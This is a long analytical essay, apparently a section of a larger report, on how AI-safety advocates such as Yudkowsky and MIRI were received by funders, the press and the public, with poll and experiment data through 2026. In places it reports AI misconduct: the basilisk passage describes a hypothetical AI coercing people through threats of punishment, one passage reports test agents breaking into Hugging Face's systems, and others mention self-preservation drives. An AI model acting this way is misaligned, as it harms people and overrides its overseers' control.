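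Russell was the kind of ally the Institute had most lacked. He had co-written the standard AI textbook, so no AI researcher could call him ignorant of the field. In August 2016 he opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from human behaviour, and rejected the usual approach of giving machines a fixed objective.

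Scott Alexander called this kind of sequence a "respectability cascade" in a 2019 post, and his later essay *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade* gives the example of being openly gay. As more respectable people sign on to something taboo, it becomes less taboo, and people with still more to lose can join them. On this account, Yudkowsky could speak first about AI risk because he had no academic career to damage. Bostrom risked more, but he was a philosopher, and philosophers may discuss strange possibilities. Once he and a few famous scientists had spoken, a computer scientist could raise the subject by citing them, without mentioning LessWrong.

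The order of events roughly fits the cascade theory, but the theory does not easily explain why earlier speakers had no such effect. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and no cascade followed. Going first can also make it harder for the next person to speak. If colleagues associate a subject with people they laugh at, a professor who takes it up has to spend time explaining that he isn't one of them. That was the complaint of 2010. The cascade and the messenger effect may both have occurred, among different audiences.

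### Karnofsky's change of mind and the grants to MIRI

In September 2016 Karnofsky published an essay about three important questions on which he had changed his mind. Two were the danger from advanced AI, which he now considered a top priority for Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, whose members he had come to rate more highly. By then AI safety had many of the endorsements he had found missing in 2012.

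He remained more cautious about MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 but said it had strong reservations about the research. Its technical advisers had reviewed several papers and compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The grant was partly a reward for MIRI's early work drawing attention to the problem. At about the same time, Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre roughly $5.6 million over five years, a little over twice as much per year.

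The next grant to MIRI, in 2017, was $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy still had doubts, but an outstanding machine-learning researcher from outside MIRI had given a very favourable review of its paper on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.1 million more in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. The much larger commitment thus followed a single technical result, much as the readers who asked for papers in 2012 had predicted. Personal ties may also have influenced the grants, because some of Open Philanthropy's advisers on AI belonged to the same social circle as MIRI's staff.

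### Progress in machine learning as a rival explanation

Academics might have taken up the subject anyway. Throughout the academic turn, AI was improving faster than most researchers had expected. A few months after Karnofsky's review, a neural network from the University of Toronto won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, and in March 2016 DeepMind's program beat one of the world's best players at Go.

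The early allies don't fit this explanation very well. Russell and Norvig discussed friendly AI in the 2009 edition of their textbook, and Chalmers wrote his paper the next year, before the breakthroughs. But these allies were few, and the thousands of signatures came after the breakthroughs. Most likely, progress in machine learning made a large audience willing to listen, while the early movement affected whom they listened to and which problems they heard about. Without Bostrom and the Puerto Rico organisers, computer scientists would surely still have studied how to make AI reliable, but they might have taken much longer to ask whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

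The two explanations also predict different things about individuals. In a cascade, people find it easier to say what they already believe, whereas progress in AI gives them a reason to believe something new. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, signed the 2015 letter along with many of his peers. He says he began to think the danger might be close only in 2023, after seeing what the latest language models could do.

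## Four public episodes and how the press reported them

Bostrom and Russell became more respectable spokesmen for AI safety after 2014, but journalists kept returning to Yudkowsky. They wrote about a post he had deleted in 2010, a 2023 essay in which he mentioned airstrikes, and a book he co-wrote in 2025. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for a slowdown themselves. Coverage of these episodes shows what journalists printed and sometimes their sources, but not what readers came to believe.

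### The deleted post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a future AI that would punish people who hadn't helped to create it. He combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a superhuman AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The other was a theory of decision-making, which is easiest to explain with a game called the prisoner's dilemma.

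Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In the example in the Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who follow the standard theory end up with $1 each. Yudkowsky argued that two players who know they reason in the same way should realise that they will make the same choice. They can then only get $10 each or $1 each, so both cooperate. They don't need to communicate, or even to be alive at the same time.

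Roko thought threats might work in the same way. If people today could predict a future AI's behaviour well enough, its policy of punishing people would affect what they did now. He suggested that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes might punish people who had known about existential risk and hadn't given all their spare income to reduce it, because the threat would bring in donations. Those who had read the argument would be in the most danger, since they could best imagine the AI, so people later named the idea a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as a reason not to build such an AI.

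Most of the LessWrong users who replied rejected the argument. An AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past, and it would have to use resources to do so. Yudkowsky later added that an AI would much prefer to have people believe the threat and then not carry it out. He also thought nobody on Earth knew enough about such an AI to be blackmailed by it, even if they tried to be.

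Yudkowsky's first response was much less measured. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him. Roko had mentioned that somebody at the Singularity Institute had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky wrote that he was banning the post to spare others the nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats. He then deleted the post and its comments, and kept the subject off LessWrong for several years.

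Outsiders could now see that something had alarmed Yudkowsky, but not what it was or why most members disagreed with it. A few months later an anonymous editor on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that criticises pseudoscience, wrote that LessWrong was suppressing an idea so horrible that knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and that the members really believed this. RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for years, partly because LessWrong's members couldn't discuss it on their own site. RationalWiki's editors also thought that Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's project, when he had been attacking it.

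The story spread slowly at first. According to RationalWiki's article, *Roko's basilisk*, people referred to "the Forbidden Post" for months, a LessWrong user came up with the present name in early 2011, and the name only began trending on Google in late 2012. In June 2014, users of the link-sharing site MetaFilter discussed it in *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*. Slate ran an article the next month under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic xkcd joked about the basilisk later that year. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022), one LessWrong member attributed the coverage to RationalWiki's high ranking in Google's results, which meant that every journalist who looked up LessWrong found the story and put it in their article.

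RationalWiki also kept a copy of the deleted post. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article on the affair as a form of implicit religion, cites that copy as its source for Roko's text.

Slate's writer claimed that at least some LessWrong members held all the beliefs that would make the basilisk dangerous. He offered no evidence beyond the ban, but in LessWrong's 2016 survey, 75 of 1,469 respondents (5.1%) said they thought Roko's argument was correct. Some of them may have been joking. Just over half of those who answered another question had worried about the basilisk at some time, but nearly nine in ten of these had worried for an hour or less. About as many respondents had read the argument on RationalWiki as in Roko's own post, so even within the community, many people knew the post mainly through the controversy about it.

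Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on Reddit in 2014. He said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and that he had never believed the original scenario. He had been shocked that Roko thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured and promptly published it. Yudkowsky said he deleted the post in case some variant of the idea did work, since reading about it couldn't do anyone any good.

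This explanation is consistent with the 2010 comment, in which Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew enough for the blackmail to work. But he also wrote there that thinking about it in detail was the one thing that could give an AI a motive. A stranger could reasonably conclude from this that he took the danger seriously. RationalWiki's mistake was to attribute the same belief to everyone else on LessWrong. Yudkowsky handled the matter poorly whichever way he saw the risk. If he thought a variant might be dangerous, he shouldn't have drawn attention to it by shouting, and if he didn't, he had no need to impose a ban.

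LessWrong's members disagreed about how much harm the publicity did. Some commenters on the Slate article in *[Link] Another "LessWrongers are crazy" article* called the episode a textbook case of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes it famous. One thought the article was good publicity, because it explained the decision theory clearly enough for a grandmother to follow and would attract the sort of people LessWrong wanted. Another pointed out that the Institute already had a bad reputation before Roko posted anything, and cited a hostile question from the audience at an AI conference that March. But the basilisk quickly added to the problem, since a newcomer in the 2010 dispute over Yudkowsky's claims was already holding the deletion against him.

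Yudkowsky then made things worse by arguing with the people who laughed. In a Reddit discussion of the xkcd comic, he posted a long attack on RationalWiki. The moderators removed it, noting that the comic hadn't mentioned RationalWiki, and later restored an edited version. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion, one member drafted the relaxed, slightly amused apology they wished Yudkowsky had written. Others proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. One member complained that Yudkowsky had removed people from a LessWrong Facebook group without warning, and that several of them, including the member complaining, had taken part in discussions of the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them. One member was glad of the affair because it had made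 them stop idolising Yudkowsky.

Journalists came to mention the story when introducing him. It also circulated independently of him, and in 2018 a celebrity connection revived it in The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

### The TIME essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Business Insider put the number of signatories at 1,125, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He gave his reasons in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March.

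He wrote that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would agree to limit the computing power anyone could use and to track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would run "some risk" of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

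Some news sites kept close to what Yudkowsky wrote. Business Insider led with the call to shut everything down, and Futurism quoted the sentence about the airstrike. Vice, however, opened *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* by saying that Yudkowsky wanted countries to use the threat of nuclear war, and that the world must threaten "to nuke countries" that continued the research.

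The headline fairly summarizes how he ranked the two disasters, but the essay doesn't propose threatening anyone with nuclear weapons. The nuclear danger in his plan is that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after an airstrike. Vice printed both passages, so anyone who read past the opening could have checked this.

Vice also raised an objection that doesn't depend on the misreading. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, or the United States bombed one in China, there would be a war, and the attacker couldn't be confident of keeping it small. Yudkowsky answered that both countries should be inside the agreement, and that the United States should make clear it wasn't seeking an advantage. His answer doesn't cover the most important case, in which one of them refuses to join. The article, published thirteen years after the deletion, also described the basilisk affair as his "previous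 claim to fame".

The nuclear version also reached LessWrong, where a member who shared many of Yudkowsky's concerns later advised him that people react badly to talk of "nuking" data centres. Another member called this a slander and pointed out that the essay described ordinary airstrikes to enforce a treaty. The first member then changed "nuking" to "bombing". Hostile journalists can't be the whole explanation for the error if somebody that familiar with the field could misremember the essay. Yudkowsky had discussed an airstrike and a nuclear exchange in consecutive paragraphs, which made it easy to remember them as one proposal.

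The member who corrected the mistake also defended the original wording, arguing that all law ultimately rests on violence. Yudkowsky had made a similar defence in an addendum soon after publication, citing George Orwell on the dishonesty of describing force in euphemisms. A critic replied that this describes treaties poorly. Countries usually enforce them with sanctions, diplomatic isolation, frozen assets or threats to stop complying themselves, and hardly ever with bombs. This is a good objection to the general claim, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's case, because he thought a single violation could kill everyone, and sanctions can take years to work. Someone else was confident that Yudkowsky had expected the reaction and decided the sentence was worth it. Yet another member thought that decision was a mistake by Yudkowsky's own standards.

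He could have been just as honest and harder to misquote if he had added a sentence saying that he meant conventional weapons, and only after diplomacy had failed. That would have made Vice's opening much harder to write.

Readers on LessWrong liked the essay more than the press did, though not unanimously. One supporter was pleased that Yudkowsky had spelled out how much he was asking for, and another had received the link from a "very non-technical friend". On the EA Forum, a link posted by jacquesthibs (2023) the same day gained 212 points. The main critic on LessWrong put the risk of disaster at about 1%, and thought everyone would agree that the proposals were deranged at that level of risk. Someone replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which would justify decades of safety research. A third participant calculated that if only advanced AI can cure ageing, a thirty-year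 ban would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths. That figure depends on a very hopeful view of what AI would do for medicine. Little of the disagreement was about tone, since someone who expected a cure for ageing and a 1% risk would have disliked the plan however it was worded.

The essay reached audiences that the earlier writing had not. At a White House briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter asked about the prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. TIME put Yudkowsky on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI that September. So the essay didn't prevent eminent people from endorsing the concern two months later, but there is little sign that it persuaded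 them, since many had been worried for years or cited the new language models as their reason.

### The book and MIRI's return to publicity

MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. Early in 2024 it announced that it would instead put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superhuman AI, because its leaders now thought that research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time.

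The community had been arguing for years about whether blunt messages work, and after the basilisk affair the argument was partly about seeming odd. According to the Alignment Forum, Peter Hurford argued that people have a limited number of "weirdness points", and that someone who promotes several strange ideas at once makes each less believable. Ozy Frantz replied that an audience won by sounding conventional will feel cheated when the strange idea comes out, whereas people who seem odd from the start attract listeners who don't mind.

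Scott Alexander described the newer version of the dispute in *Book Review*. Moderates thought a cautious approach kept them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thought the public was tired of carefully tested phrases and would respond to a plain warning. Alexander noticed that each side was saying what it believed and also thought its own message was better publicity. That coincidence is a reason to distrust either side's judgement about publicity until somebody tests it.

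MIRI tried a plain warning on a large scale on 16 September 2025, when a mainstream publisher released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They argued that the companies building superhuman AI would kill everyone if they succeeded, and they called for an immediate halt. Soares had worked at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI. Readers didn't need to know the Sequences to follow the book.

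*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well. According to an encyclopedia entry on the book, it appeared on the New York Times bestseller list of 5 October, and the publisher could soon advertise that the New Yorker and the Guardian had included it in their lists of the year's best books. A bestseller list only ranks a book against others sold that week, and some of the buyers were surely existing supporters who had ordered it in advance. But orders from a few thousand LessWrong readers can't explain why the New Yorker chose it.

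The book's endorsements are harder to interpret, because publishers print only the praise. On the British publisher's page, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was already persuaded, calls it "the most important book of the decade". Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, said more cautiously that it might prove to be the most important book of our time. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the Singularity Institute couldn't produce impressive people who endorsed its specific views. By 2025 it had at least enough praise for a very specific claim to fill a book jacket.

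Several reviewers who took the danger seriously still disliked the book. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should wake people up but regretted that it was "such a chore to read". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, described being excited about the book and hoping for a clear account of how modern AI works and why so many experts are worried, but being disappointed. These complaints matter more than a sceptic's would, because the book was meant to explain the problem to newcomers and these reviewers wanted it to succeed.

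Kraus (2025) criticised the argument itself in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review in the online law and security magazine Lawfare. Kraus treated the argument as one that might be right or wrong, depending on questions nobody has settled. The Institute had arguably been seeking that kind of review, in a publication that Washington policy people read, since 2000.

Reviewers still found it hard to leave Yudkowsky out. Kraus began with the "death with dignity" post of April 2022. Transformer began with his life story, presenting him as a figure from Greek tragedy who sets out to build a superhuman mind and then spends his career warning against one. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* acknowledged the temptation to write about the author and the cultural moment, but argued that the only question worth asking about such a claim was whether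 it was correct. Yudkowsky had been asking people to judge arguments this way since *Argument Screens Off Authority*.

### Calls to slow down from inside the companies

By the autumn of 2026, the most prominent warnings came from people building the technology. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training as a result. In early September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he had left before his shares vested.

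On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council.

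Yudkowsky had never had a reception like this, but the speaker was not the only difference. Amodei asked for much less than Yudkowsky had, with no permanent ban or airstrikes. He was also writing after three more years of rapid progress, and two months after AI agents had attacked a real company. An outsider who made the same modest proposals that September might also have got a respectful hearing, but probably would not have been given a seat at the Security Council.

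People inside the companies are also suspected of warning about AI for commercial gain, a suspicion that Yudkowsky mostly escaped. In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong noticed that many Hacker News users saw the six-month pause letter as a ploy by companies that were losing the race, and thought that Yudkowsky's demand for a total halt made his own motives clearer. Companies in the lead are instead accused of trying to protect their position. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it. A coordinated slowdown could help the leading companies by making it harder for newcomers to catch up, and a chief executive who says his product might be catastrophically powerful is also advertising it.

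Some of the evidence counts against this suspicion. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators exposes it to embarrassment whether or not its rivals slow down. Coxon's case is clearer, because he gave up unvested shares in a fast-growing company, which is good reason to believe he is sincere. His sincerity doesn't make him correct, just as Yudkowsky's didn't when he made his bet with Caplan.

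ETV Bharat (2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that Meta's chief executive, by contrast, had implied that the industry did not need to slow down. He cited Meta's decision to hold back a model as evidence that firms could manage the risk themselves.

President Trump rejected the idea within two days of Amodei's essay. Axios (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, quoted his description of the kind of president needed, which included "High IQ!". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described the accord as relying on the companies to supervise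 themselves. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

The executives got a quick answer from the president and a signed document, neither of which Yudkowsky had obtained in twenty-five years, but they didn't get a slowdown. Trump objected to slowing American technology, and his objection would have applied no matter who proposed it.

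## Polls and experiments on how outsiders judge the cause and its messengers

Since the 2010 dispute over Yudkowsky's claims, pollsters have asked many people about AI and some about effective altruism, but there seems to be no national poll on Yudkowsky or the rationalists. The polls are easy to misread because people can fear that AI will destroy humanity without having heard of the movement that spread the idea, or like the movement without believing the idea.

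### Awareness of effective altruism

Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents picked the terms they had heard of from a list. The researchers estimated that about 12% of adults would say they had heard of "effective altruism", but 8% claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. They therefore asked people who thought they understood effective altruism to explain it in their own words. Judging by the explanations, only 1% to 2% of adults had really heard of the movement, or about 1% by a stricter standard.

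Its leading figures were just as obscure. Respondents were about as likely to say they had heard of Nick Bostrom or Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, as of a made-up name. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, was known to 4%, compared with 62% for OpenAI and 18% for Sam Altman.

Hardly anyone recognised Bostrom, even though he had written a bestseller about superintelligence, so Yudkowsky was probably not much better known. Yudkowsky's own book came out that September and may have made him slightly better known. The rationalists' reputation therefore can't explain much of what the general public thinks about AI, but it could matter more within some smaller groups. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of effective altruism, and awareness was also higher among people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and those who had attended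 elite universities. AI companies, foundations and government offices hire many of their staff from these groups.

### Opinions of effective altruism

Among people who knew of the movement, 65% to 70% felt positive about it and 20% to 28% felt negative, depending on how strictly the researchers defined knowing. These percentages come from very few people, since 1% of 5,600 is 56. In the previous round, *Pulse 2024*, which covered 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, 51% of those who met the stricter standard were positive and 38% were negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the two rounds, even though the positive share rose by at least 14 points.

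The 2025 survey also comes closest to measuring how a messenger affects opinion of the cause. Sam Bankman-Fried, who publicly promoted effective altruism, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Among people who met the stricter standard, those who had heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Bankman-Fried may well have caused some of this difference, but people who have heard of FTX probably also follow technology news more closely and may have read other criticisms of effective altruism there.

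The researchers also showed a short description of effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. About 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. The description was mostly about using evidence to choose charities. It mentioned AI once, as an example of a risk to the long-term future, and didn't forecast extinction, so these responses are weak evidence of how people would react to the claims that multifoliaterose complained about in 2010. Among people who already knew the movement, 20% or more were negative about it. They were also richer, more educated and more often male, and might have reacted differently to the description too, so the gap may partly reflect who they were rather than what they had learned about the movement.

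### Fear of extinction in 2026

Many more people think AI might destroy humanity than have heard of effective altruism. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, starting the day after Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who thought it would almost certainly happen. The share who chose "almost certainly" was 17% on both the left and the right.

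Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a report on a Ukrainian-language news site, says that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought destruction was almost certain.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own, which is mostly what Yudkowsky has warned about.

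Only about one American in six chose "almost certainly", the answer closest to Yudkowsky's view, so these results don't mean that most people accept his argument. A "moderate risk" could mean one chance in a hundred to one person and one in three to another.

### Support for slowing down

Pollsters got quite different levels of support for slowing AI depending on the choices they offered. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes an online poll of 1,277 American adults. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The table paraphrases the questions from both polls alongside those from Politico and Quinnipiac.

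| American poll, 2026 | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | AI is good enough now, so pause, or continue for large benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | Slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | Four options for what American AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
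| AP-NORC, released in October | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

Politico's wording is a problem because someone satisfied with today's chatbots could choose a pause without fearing anything. Quinnipiac's respondents had more options, and most of those who wanted some restraint preferred slowing down to stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reached the same conclusion from its own September poll. Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite worldwide ban goes further than anything in the table.

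The executives' warnings may have caused some of this support, since 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down. But many Americans were already unhappy about AI. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of 1,320 adults said the government had done too little to regulate it. The interviews ended on 19 July, well before Amodei's essay, and the share had been almost the same (65%) in February and March. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September. Quinnipiac found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. None of these repeated questions was about extinction, so fear of extinction may have risen more.

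Americans don't need to trust the people giving the warnings in order to share the concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible,

74% + 73% − 100% = 47%

of respondents must have held both views. This is awkward for the 2010 argument that dislike of a speaker spreads to the cause. But distrust may work differently here. Someone who thinks that executives are reckless has more reason to fear what they are building, whereas someone who thinks Yudkowsky is a crank has less reason to fear anything.

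### Experiments on the message

Some critics of AI safety accept that extinction warnings might persuade people but object that these warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so any systematic difference between the groups should come from what they read.

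Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that one worry doesn't crowd out another, at least during a short survey. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited and an hour spent on extinction can't be spent on something else. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that attention to long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

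Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The team works for campaign and policy organisations, so they have practical experience but also a professional interest in finding a better message. Their advice is consistent with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which immediate harms worried people more. But following it may build support for rules about jobs or mental health that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

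Both teams compared messages rather than speakers, so neither can separate a reaction to Yudkowsky's forecast from a reaction to Yudkowsky.

### What AI researchers know and doubt

Most of the scoffers in the 2010 dispute were academics, so a survey of AI researchers is more relevant to the original complaint. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended. About 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, two-thirds were academics and 9% worked on AI safety.

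Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. That share was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people, and 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was the least familiar, at 77%. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well.

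About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. According to Field's summary of the much larger AI Impacts survey, roughly 40% of researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned, and Field suggests that doubt may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The data give this only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23. Squaring a correlation shows how much of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other, and here that is

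(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Even that may owe a lot to the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and mostly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. Field could check this by repeating the calculation without them.

Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor measure of knowing the argument. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is a large part of what the term means. Some doubters disagreed about timing, since 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Rapid progress since the survey may have changed more of their minds than teaching them the terminology would.

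Field didn't ask what respondents thought of Yudkowsky, LessWrong or anyone else who had made the case to them, so the survey doesn't allow a direct comparison of reputation with unfamiliarity. A few written comments suggest associations matter. One respondent complained that a text smelled of the reasoning in Ray Kurzweil's books, and another dismissed what they had read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But the first respondent also had a substantive objection, that computers with as many transistors as a brain has neurons need not be as intelligent as a person.

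A group's bad reputation could cause unfamiliarity, because a researcher who hears colleagues laugh at the group is less likely to read its work and learn its ideas. If this is common, Field would find the same correlation, but teaching researchers the concepts would only help if someone they respected did the teaching. Doubt could also cause unfamiliarity, since researchers who already find the danger implausible may see no reason to read about it. The survey therefore gives weak statistical support to unfamiliarity as an explanation for researchers' doubts. It didn't test reputation, which is still a plausible guess.

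### Testing the messenger

Field ran something close to a messenger experiment, randomly assigning respondents one of four texts. Three were a text by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention extinction. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but there was no statistically significant difference in how the texts changed their beliefs.

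This doesn't show that the speaker is unimportant. Each author had written a different text, so readers may have preferred Russell's arguments, his prose or his reputation. The groups were also tiny, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

number per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

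Answers to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 1.19 on a five-point scale. Field would have needed 16 × (1.19 ÷ 1)² ≈ 23 people per text to detect a full-point difference. Field compared each person's answers before and after reading, which helps somewhat, but the test would probably still have missed a moderate effect.

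The studies by Field, by Hoes and Gilardi, and by Trippenbach and colleagues did not test Yudkowsky or the rationalists as messengers, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. A proper test would give three groups the same short argument about AI, attributed to Yudkowsky for one group, to Russell for another and to no one for the third. To avoid lying to readers, the researchers could ask both men to approve the text first. A fourth group would read something unrelated. This group is needed to test the 2010 complaint that hearing from Yudkowsky is worse than hearing nothing. If his readers ended up more concerned than the fourth group but less concerned than Russell's, he would be a worse messenger than Russell but better than none.

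With the same spread of answers, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take

16 × (1.19 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 570

people per group, or about 2,280 in total. If only 10% of AI researchers reply, as in Field's survey, that means emailing nearly 23,000 of them. Testing tone as well, with a blunt and a cautious version of the argument, would add another 1,700 or so participants. An experiment on the general public would be easier to fill, but most people wouldn't recognise either name, so the researchers would have to add a line of biography. They would then be testing how people react to "self-taught writer" and "Berkeley professor", which is a slightly different question.

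The researchers should also let participants stop reading whenever they like, and record when they do. Survey participants feel some obligation to finish the text, while a busy academic who thinks the author is a crank never opens it. If a bad reputation does harm mainly by stopping people from reading, an experiment that measures only the opinions of people who finished would miss most of the harm.

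## What interviews and sociological studies found

Interviewers can let people raise complaints that pollsters and experimenters might not think to ask about. But interview samples are much smaller, and most of the people who have studied AI safety this way either belong to the community or are critical of it.

### A community seen from outside

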